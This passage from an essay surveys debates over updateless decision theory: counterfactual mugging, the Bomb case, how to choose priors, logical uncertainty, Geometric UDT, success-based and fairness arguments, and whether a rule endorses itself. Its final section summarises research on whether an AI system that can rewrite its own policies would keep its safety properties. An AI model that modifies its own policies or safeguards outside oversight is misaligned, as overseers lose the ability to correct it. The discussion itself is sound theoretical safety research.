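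This choice makes a large difference in Bomb. An agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb can expect to find one about once in 10²⁴ runs of the problem. When she does, she is right to believe it is there, so the problem meets observation calibration. But the simulation has the same belief in every run, and in almost all of them the real box is empty. Under subjective-state calibration, the agent can therefore be certain only that there appears to be a bomb, and must allow that she may be the simulation, as in the solutions that rely on self-locating beliefs.

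Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. He says we can reinterpret essentially all problems calibrated in the subjective-state sense as observation-calibrated ones, by treating the agent's changes of belief as Bayesian updates in a larger space of possibilities. The reverse seems to require restricting what predictors can do, though he isn't sure. He concludes that if we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average result on a problem, UDT is optimal and the two sides are no longer answering different questions.

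One of several replies open to an act-level theorist comes from David Lewis, a defender of CDT, who argued that decision theory should also tell partly rational agents what to do, including those who don't know themselves well. Similarly, a mountain guide can give good advice to climbers caught in a storm that he would never have set out in. Demski answers that a designer has no reason to build in failures of rationality or self-knowledge, but he concedes that calibration isn't always realistic, and would ideally replace it with an account of how agents learn. His answer is persuasive for someone designing an agent, but less so for someone who already exists and needs advice.

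An act-level theorist could also accept observation calibration. It allows Bomb, since an agent who takes Left will occasionally face a real bomb with accurate beliefs, so it doesn't show that she should take Left when this happens. That conclusion depends on judging her procedure by its average over all the runs. The definition of a decision problem provides no reason for her to count the other runs when she is in one where the bomb is real.

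### Does an agent share a purpose with her counterparts?

Demski has another argument, which he considers more important. When we recognise something as an agent, we see that its many parts and decisions serve common purposes, as when a heart pumps blood or an animal searches for food. An agent's parts don't normally work against one another, so good advice for its decision-points should not set them against each other. An agent seems to be in conflict with herself if she plans to pay the mugger, refuses after tails, and would have paid someone beforehand to stop her from refusing.

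*You're Not One "You"*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this kind of conflict need not be irrational. In its version of counterfactual mugging, an agent wins $2 after heads if she would pay $1 after tails, so a policy of paying is worth $0.50 before the toss. The post divides her role among three people. Alice accepts the game, Bob receives any winnings after heads, and Clare is asked to pay after tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves. Alice wants Clare to pay, but nobody would call Clare irrational for refusing. If the agent's selves before the toss, after heads and after tails also care about different futures, their disagreement is no more puzzling than Alice and Clare's. It is then sensible for the agent to pay for a way to bind a later self who wants something else.

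This comparison, like Hedden's with two prisoners, is weaker if the agent's aims never change, and after seeing tails she may still want exactly what she wanted before, which is more money. But the act-level theorist doesn't need her to be a different person. If she has always wanted money in the actual world, she can use what she learns about the coin to get it. Before the toss she favoured paying because it might win her $2, and now she knows it won't.

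Demski considers the more precise condition that no other procedure should be better for some decision-points and worse for none. This would count against Hedden's Russian nobleman, because at both ages he prefers making neither donation to making both. It doesn't count against refusing to pay the mugger if the agent at each decision-point judges by what they know at that point, because paying would leave the agent who sees tails $1 worse off. For the same reason, it doesn't require anyone to take the bomb. To require paying the mugger or taking the bomb, Demski would have to assume that the agent who sees tails still judges by the prior, which the act-level theorist denies.

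Demski doesn't insist on that assumption. He suggests that an agent may be uncertain about what to care about, and that she may have this uncertainty at all her decision-points without having the same beliefs at each about what to care about. We can divide the possible worlds into groups according to what she might care about, and require only that no other policy be better than hers in some groups and worse in none. If all the worlds are in one group, she ranks policies by the prior, as in UDT, and pays the mugger. If heads and tails are in separate groups, paying gains $2 in one and loses $1 in the other, so she may refuse. Demski says that such an agent wants her utility in the real world, and that her uncertainty includes which world is real. He admits that the details aren't worked out.

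This is a large concession. He can still claim that an agent's acts and policies should fit together, but they can now do so in either way. An agent who cares only about the actual world can refuse the mugger and take Right without being in conflict with herself.

### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement disappears once the case is fully specified. If the simulation saw an empty box, both sides recommend taking Right on seeing a bomb. If the agent will face blackmailers again, both sides can recommend refusing. A full specification also includes whether she might be a simulation and whether she will ever benefit from her policy.

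Another part of the dispute is about the word "rational", which some people apply to acts and others to policies. Both groups can agree about which plan was best and which act now has the best consequences. But the dispute isn't only about the word, because the agent still has to take one of the boxes.

More information about Bomb can't settle the remaining disagreement, because both sides already agree about what each policy yields in advance and what each act yields now. They disagree about whether a history the agent knows to be false should still count. To settle this, someone would have to show either that a rational agent must keep weighting outcomes by her prior whatever she cares about, or that giving weight to such histories is always a mistake. The arguments above show neither, because Demski's framework allows for both kinds of agent and Guaranteed Payoffs assumes that only the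 actual outcome matters.

To that extent the disagreement is about values, and a person can hold either set consistently. Someone who wants above all to survive in the world she is in has a clear reason to take Right. An updateless theorist can tell her that she would have done better to be a different kind of agent, but hasn't given her a reason to choose the option in which she burns.

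## Which prior should a policy be judged by?

An agent who is willing to pay the counterfactual mugger still needs a prior to determine whether paying is the better policy. Descriptions of the case provide one by stipulating a fair coin. Outside such examples, nobody gives her a prior, and without one no policy counts as the best.

### A coin of uncertain bias

Suppose a coin has landed tails eight times in a row. A reliable predictor then uses the ninth toss for a counterfactual mugging with a smaller prize, $500. The coin lands tails again and he asks for $100. If p is the probability of heads on the ninth toss given the first eight, a policy of paying is worth

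500p − 100(1 − p) = 600p − 100

so it is better than refusing when p is above 1/6.

Consider two people who watched all nine tosses. One has always been sure the coin is fair, so for her p is 1/2 and paying is worth $200. The other began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After eight tails and no heads, that prior gives p = 1/10, and paying is worth −$40. If both are updateless, the first should pay and the second should refuse. Under the act-level rule both should refuse, because they know the ninth toss was tails, so their disagreement about the coin no longer matters.

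A policy can take account of the first eight tosses in the usual way, because they are the same whether the ninth is heads or tails. Problems arise when observations separate branches with linked payoffs, because an updateless agent keeps the relative weights her prior gave those branches, however unreasonable those weights were.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates this with a prior that gives a 50 per cent chance to Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to choose by updated beliefs. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent with this prior refuses to pay the mugger on Earth, even though she can see that she is on Earth. Even a prior probability of 1/1,000 is enough if the lizards would pay $10 million, because refusing is then worth $10,000, while paying an ordinary mugger is worth less than $5,000.

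### Where to start

The most literal choice of prior is what the agent herself once believed. She held those beliefs, so she might have committed to the policy they favour. But she may not remember them, and she may have formed them by accident. If an uncle half-convinced her of Lizard World when she was six, judging her policy by that prior would require her to keep turning down good offers for the lizards' sake long after she stopped believing him. Someone with the same evidence and desires, but without that childhood influence, would have to accept the offers.

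She could instead use the beliefs that would be reasonable before she had any evidence. This avoids the problem with the uncle, but someone has to specify those beliefs. Treating heads and tails alike isn't enough, because both people in the coin example thought the first toss was equally likely to land either way. The prior also has to be broad enough for her to learn from whatever she encounters. Solomonoff's prior, a standard example, gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. It therefore includes a great many hypotheses like the lizard one.

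A third possibility is to use her beliefs on a fixed date, such as last Monday. She then keeps everything she had learned by Monday, including that she lives on Earth. But she will pay a mugger if she learned the result of his toss on Tuesday and refuse if she learned it on Sunday, even if the two muggings are otherwise identical. Choosing Monday seems hard to justify unless she already knows which muggers she wants to pay.

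She could also let the date move. Under a principle Demski calls Eventual Learning, she judges policies by her beliefs at some earlier time, and that time advances without limit. Suppose a mugger returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same toss, and would have paid her $10,000 every week after heads. An updateless agent with a fixed prior pays forever, since the calculation is the same each week. After a hundred weeks she has paid $10,000 for a branch that never happened. If she instead uses her beliefs from a year earlier, she stops after about 52 payments.

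This seems more sensible, but it brings back the conflict that updateless choice was meant to remove. Before the toss, she would have valued each further week of paying at $4,950, so she would have paid to bind herself to continue. Demski doesn't insist on Eventual Learning, and replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would want to stay as it is either. An agent with a very broad prior would probably want to change itself, because it could see that the prior was bad.

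### When the coin is a digit of π

People can also be uncertain about mathematics. Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Someone who doesn't know the digit can reasonably think it equally likely to be even or odd, although only one answer is possible.

In the logical version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor looks up the millionth digit of π instead of tossing a coin. An even digit counts as tails and an odd digit as heads.

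An agent with unlimited reasoning power knows the digit before she observes anything, so her prior contains no uncertainty about it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such an agent to a player who can hold an entire video game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows everything that follows from its rules. If the digit is even, a policy of paying is worth −$100, and if it is odd, nobody will ask her to pay. So she has no reason to pay, even if she chooses from her prior.

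A limited agent who hasn't worked out the digit gives each parity a probability of 1/2, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* points out that if she were writing a program to choose for her, she would want it to pay despite having a proof that the digit was even. But given that proof, paying would be like having to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

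*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) contrasts a "stupid" agent who can't compute the digit, and should pay, with a "smart" one who can. The difficult case is an agent who can't compute it now but will later. She has to decide how much of what she later proves to treat as unknown. If she treats it all as unknown, she may make sacrifices for worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5, but if she treats none of it that way, she loses bargains she would gladly have accepted before the calculation.

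The same choice arises in ordinary negotiation. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Wei Dai considers parties with different goals deciding what a shared AI system should aim at. They could agree now on how much weight each goal gets, and later find that the weights were wrong. They could let the system set the weights once it knows more mathematics. Or they could bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

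A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* notes a difficulty for the predictor. If the digit is odd, it isn't clear what the agent would have done had she checked it and found it even, because checking would have shown her that it was odd. Another commenter suggests that the predictor should count her as someone who pays if one can get from "the digit is even" to "she pays" in fewer proof steps than to "she doesn't pay". This works best when the digit is much harder to calculate than the agent's behaviour. If a very short proof shows that the digit is odd, one can use it to derive either conclusion from "the digit is even", so the comparison may reveal nothing about her.

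### Letting an early stage choose

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them in stages. It works like a market in which simple programs trade claims, and it sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Before it can calculate a distant digit of π, it will come to assign about equal probabilities to the digit being even and odd. Once it has a proof of which is correct, it raises the probability of that answer to near 1.

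Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes that an agent acting at stage n follow a policy that is chosen at a much earlier stage, f(n). The policy is a program that takes her beliefs at stage n and returns an act. For example, if f(n) is the natural logarithm of n, the policy chosen at about stage 14 determines how she uses what she knows at stage 1,000,000.

This lets her use most of what she learns, because at the early stage she can choose a policy that relies on her later beliefs. If the digit is too hard to calculate at that stage, she expects a policy of paying to be worth about $4,950. She therefore pays, even though by stage n she has calculated that the digit is even. If she can already calculate the digit at the early stage, she refuses.

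How well this works depends on how early the first stage is. An earlier stage treats more digits as unknown, but its other probabilities are also less accurate, so it may choose a foolish policy. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no principled way to choose f. The results also cover only the agent's eventual behaviour, and she takes longer to reach it if the first stage is very early.

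In a comment on the proposal, Richard Ngo suggests that the agent decide at a still earlier stage how to use the early one. Martín Soto replies that each extra stage protects her more against knowing too much, but means she makes the first decision with less knowledge.

### Learning against commitment

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that this trade-off is general. An agent who lets her acts depend on what she learns can respond better to her situation, but others can then influence her by controlling what she learns.

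In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and both want above all to avoid a crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, will never crash. But an opponent who foresees this will keep going. If the driver instead commits to keep going whatever happens, she may scare her opponent into swerving. If both commit, they crash. Even thinking about what the opponent will do can weaken a driver's position, so each has some reason to commit before she has thought much.

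She might hope to learn everything first and then decide which information to use. Soto answers that if her method for deciding depends on the information, her opponent can still exploit that method, and if it doesn't, she has decided without the benefit of what she learned.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because she can learn a fact and then respond to it as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says that her earlier self still had to decide which facts should affect her acts. That decision depends on her prior, and no rule is right for every prior. Two updateless drivers who each expect the other to give way can therefore both commit to not giving way, and crash.

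The trade-off disappears when she can foresee exactly how a fact will matter. If she knows that the millionth digit of π will come up only in a quiz and in a mugging, she can adopt a policy of using it in the quiz and ignoring it in the mugging, and get both benefits. Soto's claim is about agents who can't foresee all the situations they will face. The argument about them is persuasive, but it is informal and doesn't prove that no good compromise exists.

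One commenter would accept the simple compromise of updating on calculations but not on observations. An agent who did this would pay after a coin toss but refuse once she had calculated a digit of π. She would never be worse off for thinking clearly, and the commenter expects muggings over mathematical facts to be rare. Soto doubts that one can always separate calculations from observations. He also points out that other agents might refuse to follow the same rule and exploit her willingness to update.

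### Possibilities the agent hadn't thought of

An agent may also discover a possibility that had never occurred to her, and so had no probability in her prior. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (*Open-minded updatelessness*, 2023) call her closed-minded if she keeps her old policy. An open-minded agent asks what prior she should have started with if she had known of the possibility, and follows the policy which that prior favours.

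Their example is a version of Chicken in which the opponent moves first but can predict the agent's reply. The agent gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. She plans to keep going whatever happens, since a normal opponent will foresee this and swerve. Then she sees her opponent keep going, and it occurs to her that some opponents might be crazy and never swerve.

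Let p be the probability that her revised prior gives to a crazy opponent. A policy of always keeping going is worth −10p, because she crashes only into crazy opponents. A policy of swerving when the opponent keeps going is worth −1, because then both kinds of opponent keep going. So she should swerve if p is above 1/10. What she has just seen doesn't raise p, because she is still updateless about which kind of opponent she has met.

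A normal opponent can exploit this by refusing to swerve. That can make her think of crazy opponents, so she swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that she can't always follow the policy that is best by her revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the policy, and their example supports them. If half of all opponents are crazy, a closed-minded agent loses 5 on average to avoid ever losing 1 to a bluff.

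Their account doesn't tell her what p should be, so the original problem remains. One popular suggestion is that she should give the new possibility some probability and keep the ratios between her old probabilities the same. But learning that crazy opponents exist might also be evidence about the possibilities she already knew of.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

An agent may also be unsure which prior she ought to endorse, or what she ought to value. *Geometric UDT*, an essay that Demski published in 2025, treats this as a bargaining problem. In its example, an AI system gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that humans value puppies and that they value rainbows. It will soon be able to tell which is true. Filling a world with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are what matters, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are. The right column of the table supposes that each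 hypothesis also values what would have happened in the world where the other is true:

| Policy | Only the actual world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the left column, UDT recommends finding out what humans value and making that. In the right column, it recommends making rainbows everywhere, even after the system has learned that humans value puppies.

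Geometric UDT starts from a fallback, which is whatever the system would do if it updated in the usual way. It then looks for a policy that improves on the fallback for both hypotheses. If V₁ and V₂ are a policy's values under the two hypotheses, it chooses the policy π that maximises the product of their gains:

[V₁(π) − V₁(fallback)] × [V₂(π) − V₂(fallback)]

(A commenter noticed that two losses would also have a positive product, so one has to exclude policies that make either hypothesis worse off.) In the puppy example no such deal is possible, because more puppies always mean fewer rainbows, so the system keeps to the fallback. Suppose, though, that each thing is sometimes easier to make in the other's world, which makes two deals available:

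| Policy | Value if puppies matter | Value if rainbows matter | Average | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 90 | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| Deal A | 120 | 150 | 135 | 30 × 50 = 1,500 |
| Deal B | 100 | 175 | 137.5 | 10 × 75 = 750 |
| All rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 | Excluded |

UDT with equal probabilities picks Deal B, while Geometric UDT picks Deal A, because it divides the gains more evenly.

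Demski regards this as consistent with expected utility, unlike Garrabrant's geometric rationality. No other policy is better than Deal A under one hypothesis and at least as good under the other. Complete class theorems guarantee that such a policy maximises expected utility under some prior. Here a probability of 0.6 for puppies works, since it makes Deal A worth 132 and Deal B worth 130. Demski calls this a "fair" prior, in contrast to the "honest" prior of 1/2, which represents the system's beliefs. Like the least favourable prior in a minimax problem, the fair prior depends on which policies are available. So the system maximises expected utility, but with probabilities that come from the bargain and needn't match anyone's beliefs.

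One critic thinks the system should make rainbows when both worlds count, since they are worth more on average. Demski replies that Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever those are. That is true compared with the fallback, but if we value rainbows, making them everywhere would be worth 200, while Geometric UDT would be worth 100. The better defence is that making only rainbows would be a disaster if we value puppies, and the system will be able to see whether we do.

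A more serious problem arises if two hypotheses have exactly opposed utilities. Suppose the system also considers a hypothesis under which puppies are as bad as they are good under the first. Deal A makes this new hypothesis worse off, by −120 to −90, so the system has to reject the deal. A deal that left both opposed hypotheses unaffected would give them gains of zero, which would make the whole product zero and leave the system indifferent between that deal and the fallback. If the system considers every possible utility function, each has an opposite and no deal can help them all. Demski acknowledges this and suggests requiring agreement only from a coalition that very probably includes human values, but doesn't say how to choose one.

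The method also gives a different answer to the original mugging. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, the agent refuses to pay, because under tails she would lose $100 and gain nothing. Suppose a second mugger used the same toss but asked for $100 after heads and rewarded her after tails. A policy of paying whichever mugger asks would then gain $9,900 under each hypothesis, so she should adopt it. But if heads and tails belong to a single hypothesis, she should pay even if there is only one mugger. She therefore has to decide how to divide her prior into hypotheses before she can apply the method.

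### A standard other than accuracy

Demski concludes that choosing a prior for UDT requires some standard beyond accuracy. After the toss, the most accurate probabilities available to the agent assign tails a probability of 1. If she judges policies by them, she will refuse to pay, just as the act-level rule requires.

Such a standard would have to explain why she should keep giving weight to heads but not to the lizards, although her observations rule out both. It would have to draw the same distinction in mathematics, between a distant digit of π and 2 + 2, and it would have to cover possibilities she hasn't thought of yet. She would also need to be able to apply it without relying on the facts it requires her to ignore. She can't simply choose the prior whose policies do best on average, because calculating an average already requires probabilities.

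## Does a better record show that a rule is rational?

We can calculate how the followers of each rule would fare on average in a problem such as Newcomb's, because the problem's description gives the probabilities. If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $950,000 and people who take both average $51,000. Defenders of one-boxing therefore ask causal decision theorists, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Meacham thinks we have at least an initial reason to prefer one rule to another if we expect its followers to end up richer.

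### Rewards for irrationality

Gibbard and Harper reply that if someone predicts irrational behaviour accurately and pays well for it, irrational people will get rich. On this view, two-boxers are poorer only because the predictor left them less to take, and each did as well as she could with the boxes in front of her.

Meacham accepts that this is a consistent position but doesn't think it achieves much. It assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. An evidential decision theorist will answer that it is rational to choose an act that reliably comes with a million dollars. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that the predictor puts in the million if she expects the agent to take one box, whatever the agent's reasons, so she isn't rewarding irrationality as such.

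A better reply is that EDT has a poor record elsewhere. In transparent Newcomb, its followers take both boxes and usually leave with $1,000. Meacham describes another example from Frank Arntzenius, one of the philosophers who devised Satan's Apple. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

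If she follows EDT, she backs the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or lose, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7.

A wealth test therefore doesn't favour EDT over CDT in general. (Someone who accepts the Binding Principle would have to disregard both these cases, since an evidential agent who could bind herself in advance would avoid the losses.) The rules that do well in both versions of Newcomb's problem are those that rank policies and let the prediction vary with the policy.

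### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its main aim is to connect rationality more closely with doing well. Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham proposed theories of this kind, but Greene thinks they lacked a clear account of what success means. Greene suggests testing decision theories as a pharmacologist tests drugs, but with thought experiments.

An experiment varies one thing and holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on it. If we vary the agent's act in Newcomb's problem, the prediction stays fixed, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. If we instead vary the decision theory she uses, starting from when she could adopt it, the prediction can change with it, and theories that recommend one box yield far more. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene concludes that someone can share the causal theorist's concern with causes and still take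 one box.

The smoking lesion is different because neither the agent's act nor her theory affects who has the lesion. Smoking therefore does better in both experiments, even if smokers have a worse medical record.

Greene also requires the agents in these experiments to have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. Otherwise we might blame a good theory for the effects of a false belief, which would be like blaming a flu treatment for failing to help patients who don't have the flu. Once we remove differences in belief, ability and luck, Greene finds it odd to suppose that being rational could leave people worse off.

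This is the main reason Greene gives for testing theories rather than acts, but a causal decision theorist can resist it. She can accept the results of both experiments but say that the one about acts is the one that matters for rationality. Greene concedes that someone who cares only about the effects of acts should accept that rational agents sometimes do worse. The experimental method clarifies the disagreement, but the question of whether to vary acts or theories is very close to the original question of whether to choose acts or policies.

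Greene's tests are harder on existing policy-level theories than one might expect. McClennen's resolute chooser takes both boxes if she first hears of the prediction when someone offers her the choice, because she has had no chance to make a plan. The evidential version of Meacham's cohesive theory fails the smoking lesion test, according to Greene. The causal version passes it but has trouble with Newcomb's problem. Judged from a prior that includes no evidence, the agent doesn't know whether the prediction has already happened. If q is the probability that it hasn't, and the predictor is nearly perfect, a strategy of one-boxing gains about

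1,000,000q − 1,000

so she should take one box only if q is above 0.001. It is hard to say what q should be for someone with no evidence at all. Putting the prediction earlier in the period she might be living in would also lower q, and could change the recommendation without making one-boxers any poorer.

Even a success-first theorist like Greene doesn't always treat the richer group as the more rational one. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, one-boxers would still tend to be richer. But the agent's decision theory can't have influenced the prediction, and Greene says that such a case tests whatever produced her, not how rationally she decides.

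### One record, two comparisons

Schwarz doubts that followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT in any sense that matters. His objection is easiest to see with a full set of results. Suppose 1,000 people who always take one box and 1,000 who always take both play transparent Newcomb, and the predictor is right about 99 per cent of each group:

| | Always take one box | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
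| See the million | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
| See an empty box | 10 people, $0 each | 990 people, $1,000 each |
| Average for the group | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The one-boxers are ninety times richer on average. But two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers, both among people who saw the million and among people who saw an empty box. One-boxers have the higher average only because so many more of them saw the million.

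A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that if the predictor never makes mistakes, nobody who takes both boxes sees the million, so there is no such group to compare. Schwarz answers that he meant predictors who are reliable but fallible. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to ask which theory gets better results over a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

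Schwarz does think the group averages are relevant to a different question, which is what an engineer should build if she wants an agent that does well over its lifetime. Even then, she needn't choose FDT, because she could build an agent that follows CDT but has different desires. An agent who is too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse to pay under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Twins who care about each other's prison sentences as much as their own will both stay silent. Schwarz thinks evolution may have solved such problems this way. His agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks people practically never face it.

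### Which problems are fair?

Any rule does badly if someone punishes the people who follow it. Schwarz imagines a person who offers FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents excellent ones. A sensible engineer in that world wouldn't build an FDT agent. Most people would say that we learn nothing about FDT from this, just as poisoning everyone who takes a drug wouldn't show that the drug is ineffective.

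Greene therefore excludes problems in which the payoff depends on the theory an agent uses rather than on what she does or would do. This doesn't exclude Newcomb's problem, because the prediction concerns only how many boxes she takes. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour in it.

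Schwarz replies that "depends on" is ambiguous. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a short online reference entry, also defines fairness differently for rules that update and rules that don't. For an updateless theory, the payoff in a fair problem may depend on what the agent would do after any observation, whereas for a theory that updates, it may depend only on what she does after the observation she actually makes.

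That gives three standards of fairness, which differ in how the agent's behaviour may affect her payoff:

| Problem | Only through what her act causes | Also through predictions of what she does after what she actually sees | Also through predictions of what she would do after seeing something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella and forecast | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Newcomb's problem | Unfair | Fair | Fair |
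| Counterfactual mugging | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| A fine for using CDT | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |

Almost everyone can agree about the top and bottom rows. The theories differ on the rows in between, and each looks best under its own standard. A causal theorist who rejects counterfactual mugging as a test and an updateless theorist who accepts it are both relying on their own views of which dependences matter. Schwarz concludes that nobody has an independent criterion of fairness under which FDT always comes out ahead.

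### Paying to be bound and paying not to know

Act-level agents sometimes spend money to control their own later choices. Suppose a causal agent learns that a predictor with 95 per cent accuracy will study her tomorrow, and she expects to take both boxes afterwards. Binding herself today to take one box would raise her expected winnings by $899,000, so she should be willing to pay up to that much to do so. An agent who would take one box anyway does not need to pay.

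An act-level agent may also pay to avoid free information if, like Rhoda, she predicts that she will use it in a way she now rejects. The evidential baseball fan expects to make $0.70 a game if the predictor says nothing and to lose $0.70 a game if he speaks, so she would pay up to $1.40 a game in advance to keep him quiet.

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a case like the earlier one in which the agent could look into the opaque box before choosing. Here the experimenters will show her the contents unless she pays them $1, and the predictor has foreseen both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take. An evidential agent pays, because she would take both boxes if she saw the contents. A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not she sees the contents, and an FDT agent takes one box whether or not she does, so neither has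 a reason to pay.

Isaacs and Levinstein don't think this is a decisive objection to EDT. The agent would prefer to look and take one box, but she can't rely on herself to do that, so she pays $1 to prevent a choice she now considers a mistake.

### Paying for less alarming news

Their main case against EDT removes this excuse. John's captors toss a fair coin and will release him if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes red or green, and the probability of red is 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory after his choice, and he is certain that he chooses the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

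Paying can't affect the coin. But if John is someone who pays, he sees red more often, and a red light is weaker evidence of tails:

| | Never pays | Pays on seeing red |
|---|---|---|
| Expected red lights after tails | 1.8 | 1.89 |
| Expected red lights after heads | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Credence in torture on seeing red | 0.9 | About 0.867 |
| Probability of torture before the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected payment | $0 | $1.09 |

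Under EDT, John compares 0.9 with 0.867, so he should pay if torture is at least as bad for him as losing $61. Yet people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to add some false warnings, so that each warning is less worrying. EDT wouldn't recommend buying those warnings today, but an evidential agent would be pleased to learn that she had already bought them. In John's case, paying now is evidence that he also paid earlier.

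EDT has a partial defence. If John is a halfer about self-locating beliefs, his credence in torture is about 0.84 whether or not he pays, so he keeps his money. Isaacs and Levinstein block this defence by adding another coin toss to the case, which decides which of the two lights is bright and which is dim. John then never has the same experience twice, and halfers and thirders agree that paying lowers his credence in torture from 0.9 to 0.867.

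The revised case depends heavily on his certainty that he treats bright and dim red lights alike. If he could infer nothing about what he does on a bright red light from whether he pays on a dim one, his credence would be the same whether he paid or not. But the assumption that he treats them alike seems reasonable, since he has no reason to treat them differently.

FDT avoids the payment because the output of John's decision function doesn't affect the coin, and CDT avoids it for a similar reason. Isaacs and Levinstein don't apply Meacham's cohesive theory to the case, but both versions of it should avoid the payment too. Before the toss, following a strategy of paying gives no evidence about how a fair coin will land, so the strategy leaves the chance of torture at 0.5 and costs $1.09 on average. An evidential agent can therefore avoid the payment by using the prior to rank policies. The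 case counts against using EDT to choose acts after updating, but it gives a causal decision theorist no reason to change her view.

### When a rule endorses itself

One could also judge a rule by its own standards, by asking whether someone who follows it would choose to keep following it. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem if the agent asks this before the prediction, because adopting a rule that takes one box would then be far better by causal standards than keeping CDT. CDT also fails in Satan's Apple, since a rule of stopping after 100 pieces would keep Eve in the Garden. Meacham showed that EDT fails in transparent Newcomb.

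A rule can fail because the agent expects to lose information or change her values, rather than because the rule is defective. Meacham considers an agent who knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. She would now rate "always bet on heads" above EDT, but only because she expects to have worse information later. Someone who cares about other people's happiness but expects to care only about money in future might likewise want to bind her later self. Meacham's test therefore excludes such agents.

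A failure under these conditions is a real disadvantage, because the agent would pay to change how she will choose, but it isn't a contradiction. A causal decision theorist evaluates the act of adopting a rule by its effects, like any other act, and may find that adopting a different rule has better effects. She can accept this for the same reason she accepts that it can be rational to acquire an irrational disposition.

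### Agents that could rewrite themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study self-endorsement in agents that can modify their own policies. They want to know whether an AI system would preserve its safety properties if it could change itself, and they describe their results as mathematical sketches. One stage of an agent "trusts" another if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second.

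Demski and colleagues show that UDT1.1, which compares complete policies, never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy to every policy without self-modification. Suppose a policy has a robot rewire itself so that it will refuse a later offer. Another policy has the same outward behaviour, but the robot only pretends to rewire itself and then refuses the offer anyway. Demski and colleagues assume that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility, so the policy with real rewiring is no better than the one with pretended rewiring. The same argument applies to any self-modifying policy.

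The assumption excludes an environment that punishes agents for staying as they are. An agent with no preference for changing itself might still be indifferent to a change, so the conclusion doesn't show that it prefers to stay as it is. Demski and colleagues also find the proof unsatisfying because UDT1.1 makes a single choice that covers everything, so no stage of the agent has to rely on a later stage whose decisions it can't foresee.

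UDT1 chooses one act at a time, so it may not trust itself to make the right choices at other times. It can get stuck like the agent who plays Hi-Lo with herself and chooses left both times, because changing either choice alone would lower her payoff. If she could choose right and also rewire herself to choose right next time, she would get 2 instead of 1, so she would prefer to modify herself.

Demski and colleagues first rule out such traps by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its acts also looks at least as good. UDT1 then never strictly prefers to modify itself, but they admit that the assumption does nearly all the work. A more detailed theorem reaches the same conclusion from five assumptions:

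- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further modification.
- Modifying a response is worth the same as pretending to modify it when the policy already contains the new response.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT1.
- For any two observations, it is certain that the act it would choose for one of them by itself is also part of the best pair of acts.
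- It expects an act chosen by maximising to be at least as good as the best act available, even if it doesn't yet know which act that is.

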